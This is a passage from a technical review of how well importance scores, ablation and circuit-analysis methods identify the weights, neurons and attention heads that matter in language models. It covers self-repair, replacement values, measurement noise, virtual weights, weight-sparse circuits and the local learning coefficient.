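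Shapley values take a great deal of computation. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues also scored the 256 experts of the language model Mixtral 8x7B, using 1,000 random orders, and this took almost nine days on one processor. Scoring billions of individual weights this way is impractical.

### Scores that include the gradient

Scores that include a gradient tend to agree with ablation better than scores that don't. In *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan removed filters from an image classifier one at a time. A filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. The table shows how well four scores correlated with the drop in the network's output for its chosen label.

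| Score | Correlation with ablation |
|---|---|
| Activation (the filter's output) | 0.07 |
| Internal influence (gradients summed from a blank image to the real one) | 0.49 |
| Conductance (the same, but counting how much the filter changes along the way) | 0.79 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that this test favours gradient × activation. Removing one filter out of thousands is a small change, and a gradient predicts the effect of small changes almost by definition. In another test, they used each score to pick five filters and trained a new classifier on those alone. Conductance gave 68.9% accuracy and gradient × activation 56.9%. Gradient × activation was therefore worse than conductance at finding filters that carry useful information, even though it best predicted the effect of ablation.

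Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026, *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*) compared weight × gradient with magnitude alone and gradient alone. They ranked the weights of three language models with 3 to 12 billion weights and zeroed sets of the top-ranked ones. Llama-3.2-3B's score fell to nearly zero on most tasks after it lost about 1,500 weights chosen by weight × gradient, or one in every two million. Removing the same number chosen by magnitude or gradient did much less harm. Qwen3-4B still solved a simple sum after losing 8,000 weights chosen by magnitude or gradient, but after losing 8,000 chosen by weight × gradient, it repeated one word endlessly or miscounted.

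The sign of this score didn't predict whether removing weights would help or harm the models. Datta and colleagues define the score as −w × g, the first-order estimate from the third section of how much the loss rises when a weight is removed. Removing the weights with the most negative scores should therefore lower the loss, but it ruined the models, as did removing those with the most positive scores. So a large score of either sign indicated a fragile weight. The estimate leaves out interactions between the removed weights. It also leaves out curvature, which is why it had the wrong sign for weight A in the third section.

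Datta and colleagues did not remove weights one at a time or include curvature scores in this test. They did include one curvature score, Optimal Brain Surgeon, in a gentler experiment that rounded most weights to four bits and kept only the highest-scoring groups at higher precision. Llama-3.2-3B then averaged 29.2% on programming problems when the groups to keep were chosen at random, 29.7% when chosen by weight size, 34.8% by Optimal Brain Surgeon and 35.2% by weight × gradient. The difference between the last two is too small to show which is better, and on Gemma-3-12B all four methods scored within about a point of each other.

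Adam's squared-gradient accumulator has passed a similar test for groups of weights. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes pruning 70% or 90% of the weights in OPT-125M, a small language model. Scoring the weights with squared gradients recomputed from as many as 2,048 text samples did not consistently give better perplexity than using the stored accumulator. However, perplexity after such heavy pruning is weak evidence about the effect of removing any one weight.

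### Two weights that cover for each other

A score can match ablation poorly because removing one weight at a time can miss weights that matter together. Suppose weights P and Q both equal 1 and both receive an input of 1. The network adds the two products and uses one ReLU unit to cap the sum at 1. The target is 1 and the loss is squared error. A third weight, R, also equals 1 but feeds a unit whose output isn't used. Removing any one of the three weights leaves the loss at 0, so ablation rates P and Q as no more important than R, even though removing P and Q together raises the loss to 1.

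With P and Q both in place, the sum is 2, the output is 1 and the loss is 0. Removing either one lowers the sum to 1, but the loss is still 0. Removing both lowers the output to 0 and raises the loss to 1.

| Weight | Magnitude | Gradient, curvature and Fisher scores | Loss added by removing it alone | Loss added by removing it after P or Q | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
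| Q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither single ablation nor any of the low-compute scores distinguishes P and Q from the useless weight R. The Shapley value does, because in half of all removal orders P is removed after Q, and removing P then has an effect.

Weight decay makes redundancy this perfect less likely. It would shrink P and Q to about 0.5 each, because the loss doesn't rise until their sum falls below 1. Removing one would then raise the loss by 0.25, and removing both would raise it by 1, twice the sum of the separate effects.

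Weights can also interact in the opposite way, so that each looks critical when removed alone although the pair contributes nothing. If P is 1, Q is −1 and the correct output is 0, removing either one raises the error by 1, but removing both leaves the error unchanged.

Because of such interactions, removing some parts changes the importance of others. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) compares the importance rankings of a language model's surviving parts before and after pruning. The rank correlation was 0.95 to 0.98 after removing 10% of the model but only 0.69 to 0.77 after removing half. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that removing the eight blocks of Mistral that seemed least important reduced its accuracy on maths problems to 0.22. Rescoring the blocks after each removal led to a different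 selection, with an accuracy of 0.44.

### Later layers that compensate

Language models contain pairs much like P and Q. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, a later one often partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which forces a model to cope with missing parts and might otherwise have explained the effect.

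*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of ablation in a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small. The model should complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads (units within an attention layer) normally supply the name. Removing all three reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

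Gong and colleagues also proved that a backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a useless part, as Q and R do. They therefore removed the three main heads first and measured how much more each remaining head then mattered. This ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablation. When they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was 40%, so the experimenter has to know which part to remove first.

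When a head is removed, the rest of the model usually compensates only partly. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) compared each head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token with how far that score falls when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3, which the paper calls self-repair. In Pythia-1B, many heads showed some self-repair over a million tokens of text, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

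Some self-repair happens without any backup, because a language model rescales its activations to a standard size before using them. Removing a head often makes the total activation smaller, so the rescaling enlarges the remaining contributions. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this effect.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains much of the rest without assuming dormant backups. In each of four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the right verdict on whether a statement was true. Other neurons always reduced this preference, but their effect shrank as the main neurons' signal weakened. Removing the main neurons therefore also weakened this opposing effect, which looks like repair.

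Their formula for a downstream neuron's contribution to the verdict is

contribution = own part + γλ

λ is the strength of the main neurons' signal, normally 1 and −1 when reversed. γ is negative for a neuron that opposes the main ones. The experimenters tested 81 neurons and similar components. γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, and negative for 52 of those 68. The experimenters had picked all 81 because they write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportion of opposing components may differ elsewhere. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation on this task, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate.

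Ablation shows what happens when a part is removed, but self-repair can hide what the part normally does. A stable weight could therefore do useful work yet have almost no ablation effect. Even if removing stable weights one at a time did no harm, they might still be important as a group.

### What to put in place of the missing part

Most ablation experiments replace the removed part with zero, but zero isn't always a neutral value. Suppose a weight of 0.5 receives an input that averages 3 and always lies between 2.9 and 3.1. Zeroing the weight lowers the next unit's sum by about 1.5. Replacing the weight's contribution with its average changes the sum by at most 0.05, because this removes only the variation. If later layers depend on that nearly constant 1.5, the weight will look critical when it is zeroed but almost useless when its contribution is averaged.

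Zeroing can even strengthen a signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for true statements and 2 for false ones. The midpoint, 4, carries no information about truth. A false statement normally puts the activation 2 below the midpoint, but zeroing puts it 4 below, which doubles the strength of the "false" signal. By Ahmad and colleagues' measure, zeroing gives a λ of 2 for the false statement and −2 for the true one, while removing the signal would give 0 for both.

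*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists several alternatives to replacing a part's activation with zero: using its average activation, using its activation from a different input, adding random noise, or using the constant that harms the model least. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) develops the method that uses this constant. It is meant to separate the damage caused by losing the part's information from the extra damage caused by an unsuitable replacement value.

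Whether a unit's activation is replaced with zero or with its average matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on the units most involved in grammar. The damage they caused had a correlation above 0.98 in five model families, 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2. Average activations are already close to zero in the five families, so the two methods make nearly the same change, but in GPT-2 the averages are often not close to zero.

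Experimenters who replace weights instead of activations must also choose a replacement value. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that replacing weights in Gemma-3-1B with the average of their whole matrix had nearly the same effect as zeroing them. Row and column averages had less consistent effects on the generated text.

Another control replaces a part's output with a meaningless signal of equal size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applied this control to an image model and found that how much the other blocks compensated depended on what the removed block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

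### Effects too small to measure

A more basic problem is that the effect of removing one small part may be smaller than the measurement error. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) studied four models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights that write out their reasoning before answering maths problems.

In Mishra's tests, the result depended first on which tokens the loss covered. Mishra scored each head by how much the loss rose when the head's output was replaced with an average, then removed the lowest-scoring heads. Once a model has written its reasoning, the final answer is nearly certain, so the loss on the answer tokens is only 0.00009 to 0.0036, and removing a head has little visible effect on it. With scores from the reasoning tokens, one 1.5-billion-weight model kept about half its accuracy after losing 40 of its 336 heads. With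 scores from the answer tokens, its accuracy was 27.6 percentage points lower than with scores from the reasoning tokens, and the gap was 32.2 points in the other model of that size. Results for the 7-billion-weight models were too variable to be conclusive.

Removing the heads with the smallest weights was worse still, reducing the first model's accuracy from 63% to 1.2%. Weight magnitude was a very poor predictor of the effect of ablating heads in these models.

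Mishra then examined single neurons in the feed-forward layers. Ablating one changed the loss by a median of 0.000024. A sham change no larger than a rounding error altered the loss by about 0.0001, four times as much, so a typical neuron's effect is too small to detect. Mishra computed the rankings separately on two halves of the text to check whether they were reproducible.

| Neurons removed together | Rank correlation between the two halves |
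|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

A score that takes little compute could not have predicted how single neurons ranked by the effect of ablation, because the ranking from one half of the text couldn't predict the ranking from the other. Only groups of about 100 neurons gave reproducible results.

The effects of removing single neurons didn't add up to the effect of removing them together, either. For each of 50 groups of 100 neurons, Mishra compared the sum of the individual effects on the loss with the effect of removing the whole group. All 50 sums were negative, which predicts a lower loss, but removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 cases. The group effects were also typically only about a tenth as large as the sums.

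Mishra concludes that individual effects cancel within a group. This may be partly right, but real effects with random signs would not give 50 negative sums in a row. A small error shared by all the measurements would produce this pattern, for example if the measured loss of the intact model were slightly too high. Each sum would include that error a hundred times, while the group's own measurement would include it only once.

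The neuron scores could be another source of error because they came from a gradient-based approximation, which had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with true ablation and failed a check that Mishra had set for it. Such an approximation ignores curvature, so it tends to underestimate the harm of removal. The 90% figure is therefore good evidence against adding up single-neuron scores, but weaker evidence that the neurons really cancel one another.

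Scores still predicted the effect of removing large groups of neurons. Removing the 1% of neurons with the highest scores raised the loss by 0.70, while removing random groups of 1% to 10% raised it by no more than 0.085. Some individual weights and neurons also have effects far above the measurement floor, such as super weights and the neurons behind the true-or-false verdicts in Ahmad and colleagues' study. Mishra's result concerns typical neurons and an average over long stretches of reasoning.

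The effect of ablating a single weight is harder to measure. Each neuron in Mishra's smaller models has about 4,600 weights, so a group of 100 neurons has about 460,000. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) zeroed weights one at a time in four much smaller models, including Pythia-70m and two models trained with nearly all their weights at zero. The change in loss ranged from more than 0.001 to less than 0.000001, where measurement noise dominates. For every weight sampled from Pythia-70m, the change was less than 0.0001, too small for Mishra's experiment to detect.

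### The missing test of stability

No published study seems to have ranked the weights of a large language model by stability and then ablated them one at a time. Several come close:

- Subramanian and colleagues removed super weights and measured how much fine-tuning changed them, but did not compare stable weights with unstable ones of the same size.
- *Systematic Weight Evaluation for Pruning Large Language Models* (2025) scores weights by their logged sizes throughout training, but uses the scores to prune many weights at once.
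- Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, compared how far weights move with their Fisher scores, not with the damage from removing them.

A link between a weight's stability and its importance could come from rounding. Shiromani found that when training stored the weights only in bfloat16, between 36% and 99% of them never changed, and the size of a weight's change was related to its Fisher score. The relation disappeared when training kept a more precise copy of each weight.

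*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) examines a different kind of persistence, the survival of features through pruning. Features here are patterns of activation that a second network extracts from a language model. Those that survived almost unchanged were no more important than those that didn't. The effect of removing a feature on the model's predictions differed by at most 1.2% between the two groups.

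The missing experiment would take little compute on a small model such as Pythia-70m. Anyone can use its public checkpoints to compute displacement, sign persistence and an approximate settling time for each weight. Estimates of late fluctuation would be rougher, because the checkpoints are far apart. Ablating about 3,000 weights one at a time would be enough to detect a correlation as weak as 0.05 between stability and damage among weights of similar size, if the measurements were precise. With 100,000 tokens of text per ablation, this should take no more than a few hours on one processor.

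The experimenters would first have to check that the damage ranking can be reproduced on different text. If it can't, they could compare large groups of steady and unsteady weights matched for size and layer, but the result would apply only to groups. Removing weights in pairs or groups would also help catch backups like Q, which ablating one weight at a time misses.

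## Do the scores find the weights that make up circuits?

A large ablation effect shows that a network depends on a weight, but not what the weight does. Researchers use circuit analysis to try to find that out. They pick a behaviour, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, look for the parts of the network that produce it, and test their account by changing those parts. They usually draw the circuit as a diagram, with those parts as nodes and the connections between them as edges.

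Most studies use attention heads and whole feed-forward layers as nodes. A single head in Pythia-1B has about two million weights, so such a circuit hardly narrows down which weights matter. Smaller nodes such as neurons would help, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

### Why one weight can belong to many circuits

Networks seem to represent more features (such as "this text is French") than they have channels, so features have to share channels. Researchers call this superposition.

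Suppose a model has to connect each of three tokens to its usual successor, but has only two channels to pass the information through. It can spread the three pairs evenly around a circle:

| Pair | Weight on channel 1 | Weight on channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Each token writes its row of numbers into the channels, and its successor reads the channels using that same row. Multiplying two rows entry by entry and adding the products gives the strength of a connection. The three wanted connections have strength 1, and the six unwanted ones have strength −0.5.

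Every non-zero weight takes part in two or three of these connections. If we zero the −0.5 weight from token 2 to channel 1, token 2's unwanted connection to successor 1 disappears. But its wanted connection weakens from 1 to 0.75, and its unwanted connection to successor 3 strengthens from −0.5 to −0.75. The weight's ablation effect combines all three changes, so we can't tell from it which connection the model needed.

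The strengths of the connections are called virtual weights because the model doesn't store them. Virtual weights that are useless or harmful are called interference weights.

### Virtual weights in a one-layer model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) calculated every virtual weight in a language model with 2.9 million stored weights. The model has one layer, with four attention heads and 1,024 neurons, and all its signals pass through 256 channels. To avoid neurons with several meanings, they trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates the feed-forward layer using 4,096 features. They added the transcoder's error back, so the expanded model gives the same output as the original.

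The inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and there is one output for each token.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to output, directly | 21 million |
| Input to output, through an attention head | 84 million |
| Input to feature, directly | 21 million |
| Input to feature, through an attention head | 84 million |
| Feature to output | 17 million |
| Input to input, setting where each head attends | 105 million |

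The total is 331 million, over a hundred times the number of stored weights. A direct connection from a token to an output is a sum of 256 products, one for each channel, so changing a single stored weight is never equivalent to removing one virtual weight.

Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much removing a weight would change the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to an output, it is

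effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the signal reaching the weight and p is the probability the model gives to that output. This has the same form as the Optimal Brain Damage score, ½hw², with Fisher information in place of the curvature h.

Helpfulness is the ablation effect (the rise in loss from removing the weight), so it is negative for a harmful weight. Expanding their formula for small effects shows how the two scores are related:

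helpfulness ≈ w × average of s(f − p) + effectiveness

Here f is 1 when the output is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. The first term is the weight × gradient estimate from the third section. This term can stay negative because virtual weights share channels. If training could set every virtual weight separately, it would make the term zero, and every effective weight would be helpful.

Suppose two connections from the same source token both have a strength of 1. One leads to a token that follows 10% of the time, and the model gives it a probability of 10%. The other leads to a token that never follows, and the model gives it 0.1%. Each time the source token appears, the useful connection lowers the loss by 0.035 on average, and the harmful one raises it by 0.0006. The useful connection has an effectiveness of 0.045 and the harmful one 0.0005, so effectiveness ranks them correctly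 even though their magnitudes are equal.

### From "IN" to "utions"

Turner and colleagues' main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make the model's predictions worse.

This connection does little damage because other connections usually outweigh it. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective connections from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted these connections by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second. Both are common continuations in upper-case text.

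Large virtual weights aren't always misleading. One feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest connections to pieces of Chinese characters, and those connections are helpful. But a feature that responds to the ends of French words has large connections to Arabic script that are useless or harmful.

Size was misleading for a third feature, which activates on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but they reach the feature by two routes whose effects nearly cancel. The direct connection from the line-break token is weakly positive, and the connections from other whitespace tokens are strongly negative. Sorting by effectiveness brought these token connections to the top, and they explained the feature's behaviour. Attention supplies the signal that the text is code, and the negative connections keep the feature from activating on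 other whitespace.

### How much interference the scores can remove

Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 virtual weights, chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed together in the middle range, and the weights at the top were all helpful. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

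They then removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Before they removed any, the loss on new text was 3.38 nats (the unit of a loss calculated with natural logarithms).

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest virtual weights first did much more damage at every level of pruning. But even the best pruned models were far from simple. Removing 85% of the virtual weights still left about 50 million. Removing 99% left roughly as many virtual weights as the original model has stored weights, but it seriously damaged the model.

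A better score might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, though many of these effects were tiny. About 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. Turner and colleagues suspect that the solution is to choose better features rather than a better score.

They attribute interference to the shared channels, which is probably right for a connection like "IN" to "utions". However, the loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some harmful connections. Weight decay might also have shrunk some useless ones, but the model was trained without it.

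Computing effectiveness takes forward passes over about 537 million tokens, but a single run scores every virtual weight. Helpfulness takes little computation for connections that lead directly to an output, but a lot for the rest. Larger models also have far more virtual weights. Turner and colleagues therefore don't expect either score to scale easily to the largest models.

They studied only the finished model, so they didn't test whether useful connections are more stable than interference. Virtual weights may suit that test better than stored weights. This model has no normalisation, so we could rotate its 256 channels and change nearly every stored weight without changing any virtual weight or the output. Displacement measured on stored weights would count that rotation as a large change.

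### Models with almost all weights at zero

Another approach is to train a model whose stored weights are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They increased the sparsity gradually, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. They kept computing gradients for the zeroed weights, so those weights could become non-zero again.

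Each neuron has too few connections to mix many unrelated features. An edge in these circuits is a single stored weight, and a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a channel.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task they trained a mask, a set of on-off switches for the nodes, to keep the loss low with as few nodes as possible. They set each switched-off node to its average activation. At the same loss, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model of similar overall ability. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

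The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, so most of those edges aren't part of this circuit.

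A circuit for nested lists measures nesting by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause errors. The unpruned model did fail to close long nested lists correctly, as this predicts. That failure is stronger evidence than a low loss after pruning, because the masks had not been trained to produce it.

For this approach, Gao and colleagues had to train new models, which are very inefficient to train and run, and spent about one researcher-day interpreting each of three circuits. They also struggled to keep the circuits interpretable when scaling beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Some nodes had a clear meaning on the task but not on other text. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) addresses this problem by using language models to test whether single weights can be understood across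 all the training data.

### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori repeated Gao and colleagues' main experiment. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as they had found, but some of these circuits didn't work the way the full model did.

One of Drori's tasks was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori then replaced the correct answers with nonsensical ones, "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. A search over masks can evidently assemble a circuit for a behaviour the model never learned.

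Even circuits for real tasks could misrepresent how the full model works. In one circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the text, whereas in the full model it focused on the name. Some nodes also responded to different things after pruning.

Another test used sentences with two names, where the pronoun had to match the first. During pruning, the names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81.

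Drori also compared circuit membership with ablation. Of the 20 nodes whose removal hurt the full model most, few appeared in the circuits. The circuits may have missed important nodes, but many of the absent nodes had no clear meaning, and Drori suspects that they mainly keep activations at their usual level. If so, a score that perfectly predicts the effects of ablation would still be a poor way to find circuits.

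These results don't show that Gao and colleagues' own circuits are wrong. Drori used different models and mostly set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average value, which gave smaller and possibly less faithful circuits. The criticism applies to the pruning method, not to sparse training itself.

### Splitting weights into learned components

Removing many nodes at once can be misleading because their effects may cancel. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to prevent this by testing many different combinations of removals. They also give up single weights as the unit of analysis and split each weight matrix W into a sum of simple matrices:

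W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each of these matrices, called a subcomponent, detects one pattern in its input (v) and writes one pattern to its output (u). A stored weight is the sum of contributions from many subcomponents. For example, a weight of 0.3 could be the sum of 0.8 from one subcomponent and −0.5 from another. A score based on magnitude would rank this weight as small, but zeroing it would disturb both subcomponents.

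A separate network estimates how much each subcomponent is needed at each position in a text, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (fully needed). Training pushes these estimates down but also requires the model's output to stay the same when the unneeded subcomponents are partly or wholly removed in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues test some combinations at random and search for others that change the output as much as possible. If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing only one changes the output, so both must count as needed.

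They applied the method, called VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, leaving out its token embeddings. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed, about 10,000 were used, and an average of 205 were needed at each position. Many attention-layer subcomponents spanned several heads, which suggests that a head isn't always the right unit either.

| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
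| Original | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 |
| Needed subcomponents, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 |
| Needed subcomponents only, by several definitions | 2.94–3.02 |

The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training computation, so the needed subcomponents leave out much of what it learned.

The decomposition also fails under a long search for harmful removals. The output's divergence from the original was 0.83 nats after 20 search steps and 25 nats after 160. Guessing evenly among all 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8 nats. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't necessarily desirable. Still, some subcomponents that the method counts as unneeded can matter in combination.

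VPD reproduced the original model better than transcoders with the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both methods trained on the same objective. Training a decomposition also takes far more work than reading a score from the optimiser. The decomposition describes one finished model, so following a subcomponent through training would require decomposing earlier checkpoints and matching up the results.

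### Circuits across checkpoints

If circuits form early and keep the same parts, training history could help researchers find them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. For each example of a task, it scores the model's 272 attention heads and feed-forward layers using a gradient-based estimate of the effect of ablating each one. The top 10% form that example's circuit. Reuse is the average share of a circuit's parts that appear in at least 95% of the examples' circuits.

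Reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, reuse was 7–19% on addition and 19–26% on the Mary-and-John task from the previous section. But reuse compares examples at one checkpoint, so a decline doesn't show that a circuit's parts changed over time. The model may have begun to use different parts for different examples.

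Ablation gave a clear result only for the Mary-and-John task, because accuracy on most of the others was close to chance for most of training. For this task, a larger circuit drawn from the top 30% of parts was necessary from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage. Removing it eliminated 50–70% of the model's accuracy beyond the loss from removing random parts. After a final stage on selected data, that figure fell to 9–13%.

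The learning rate falls during this final stage, which by itself makes every weight look steadier (see the second section). Measuring late fluctuation could therefore make the model look settled just as it came to depend much less on this circuit.

Circuits made of heads and layers may also be too coarse to explain a particular task. In five other models, removing a task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage than removing another task's circuit. For circuits made of single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points, but the neurons shared by at least half the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. The circuit found also depends on the scoring method. Circuits that two methods produced for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (shared parts divided by all the parts in either), lower than the 0.56 overlap between circuits that one of those methods produced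 for different tasks.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracks individual attention heads through the training of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE to find induction heads. These heads help the model continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting "B" after "A B … A". A test of where each head attends, run after only 0.3–2% of training, found two-thirds of the final induction heads. But it also picked out many heads that were not in the final set, so the early and final sets overlapped by only about a third.

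Both can be true if the early set contains many heads that later drop out. Suppose the test finds ten heads early and six at the end, with four in both. The early test then found four of the final six, but the overlap is 4/12, because the two sets contain twelve different heads in total.

Xu removed groups of heads to see what had become of the heads that dropped out. Those that became attention sinks no longer mattered for the task. Others had begun to attend to earlier copies of the current token and still mattered, because finding the earlier copy is one step in continuing a pattern. The attention test missed these heads because their role had changed.

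### The local learning coefficient

Another way to follow parts of a model through training is to measure how freely their weights could change without raising the loss. The local learning coefficient, λ, comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many settings of the weights give the same output. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

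V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

For a single weight at a distance x from its best value, it works like this:

| Rise in loss | Values of x that keep it below ε | λ | Curvature at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 2 |
| x⁴ | between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0 |
| none | any | 0 | 0 |

Curvature doesn't distinguish the second weight from the unused third one, but λ does. λ also accounts for weights that can compensate for each other. If the loss depends only on the sum of two weights, as in (x + y)², then λ is 1/2 for the pair, not 1.

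Researchers can't calculate λ directly for a language model, so they estimate it. Starting from the finished weights, they take noisy training steps, with a pull that keeps the weights close to their final values, and measure how much the loss rises on average. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) did this for one attention head at a time, keeping the rest of the model fixed. The model had two attention layers and no feed-forward layers.

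Wang and colleagues plotted each head's estimate over training. When they grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the types of head they had identified from attention patterns and ablation. They couldn't group the heads confidently from the final values alone, so the training history added useful information.

However, the coefficient measures complexity, not importance. Heads that had memorised many common phrases had high values, while induction heads, which follow a simple rule, had low ones. Discarding the heads with the lowest values would remove some of the best-understood parts of the model.

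Measuring the coefficient on particular kinds of text gave more specific clues. Two induction heads had nearly the same value on ordinary text, but one had a higher value on computer code. When Wang and colleagues ablated that head, many of the predictions that worsened most involved punctuation and special characters.

They also used the curves to find a first-layer head that had changed roles. Ablating it affected one set of phrases at step 8,500 and bracket matching by the end of training. Further interventions showed that by then it was passing information to a head in the second layer.

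In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested the idea in a much larger model, Pythia-1B. They used interventions to identify a bracket-matching circuit, then compared it with measurements of all 144 heads and feed-forward layers at 154 checkpoints. The usual sampling method didn't work at this scale. With standard settings, it moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. Pulling the weights back strongly enough to prevent this made the result independent of the loss.

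Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the samples to a region where the predictions stayed the same and calculated Fisher information separately. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's total Fisher information correlated with changes in its ablation effect (median rank correlation 0.51). Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it is weaker evidence about which components belong to the circuit. An estimate of how many directions the data constrain was more specific to each component, but it didn't track a circuit component's growth after it had formed.

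### Units, costs and a test of stability

All these methods include some check by intervention, but only weight-sparse models let researchers treat a single stored weight as part of a circuit.

| Method | Unit | Main cost | Check by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher effectiveness (Turner and colleagues) | virtual weight | forward passes over 537 million tokens | removed samples of single weights and large groups |
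| Weight-sparse training (Gao and colleagues) | stored weight, with masks on nodes | a new model, then a mask for each task | removed the circuit, and everything else |
| VPD (Bushnaq and colleagues) | subcomponent of a matrix | training a decomposition of the model | random and worst-case removals |
| Reuse (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*) | head or feed-forward layer | several gradients per example at each checkpoint | removed circuits, with random controls |
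| Attention test (Xu) | head | forward passes at each checkpoint | removed groups of heads, with random controls |
| Local learning coefficient (Wang and colleagues) | all the weights in a head | repeated sampling for each head and checkpoint | ablated heads and changed the signals between them |
| Fisher information over training (Ji and colleagues) | head or feed-forward layer | measurements of 144 components at 154 checkpoints | removed components singly and together |

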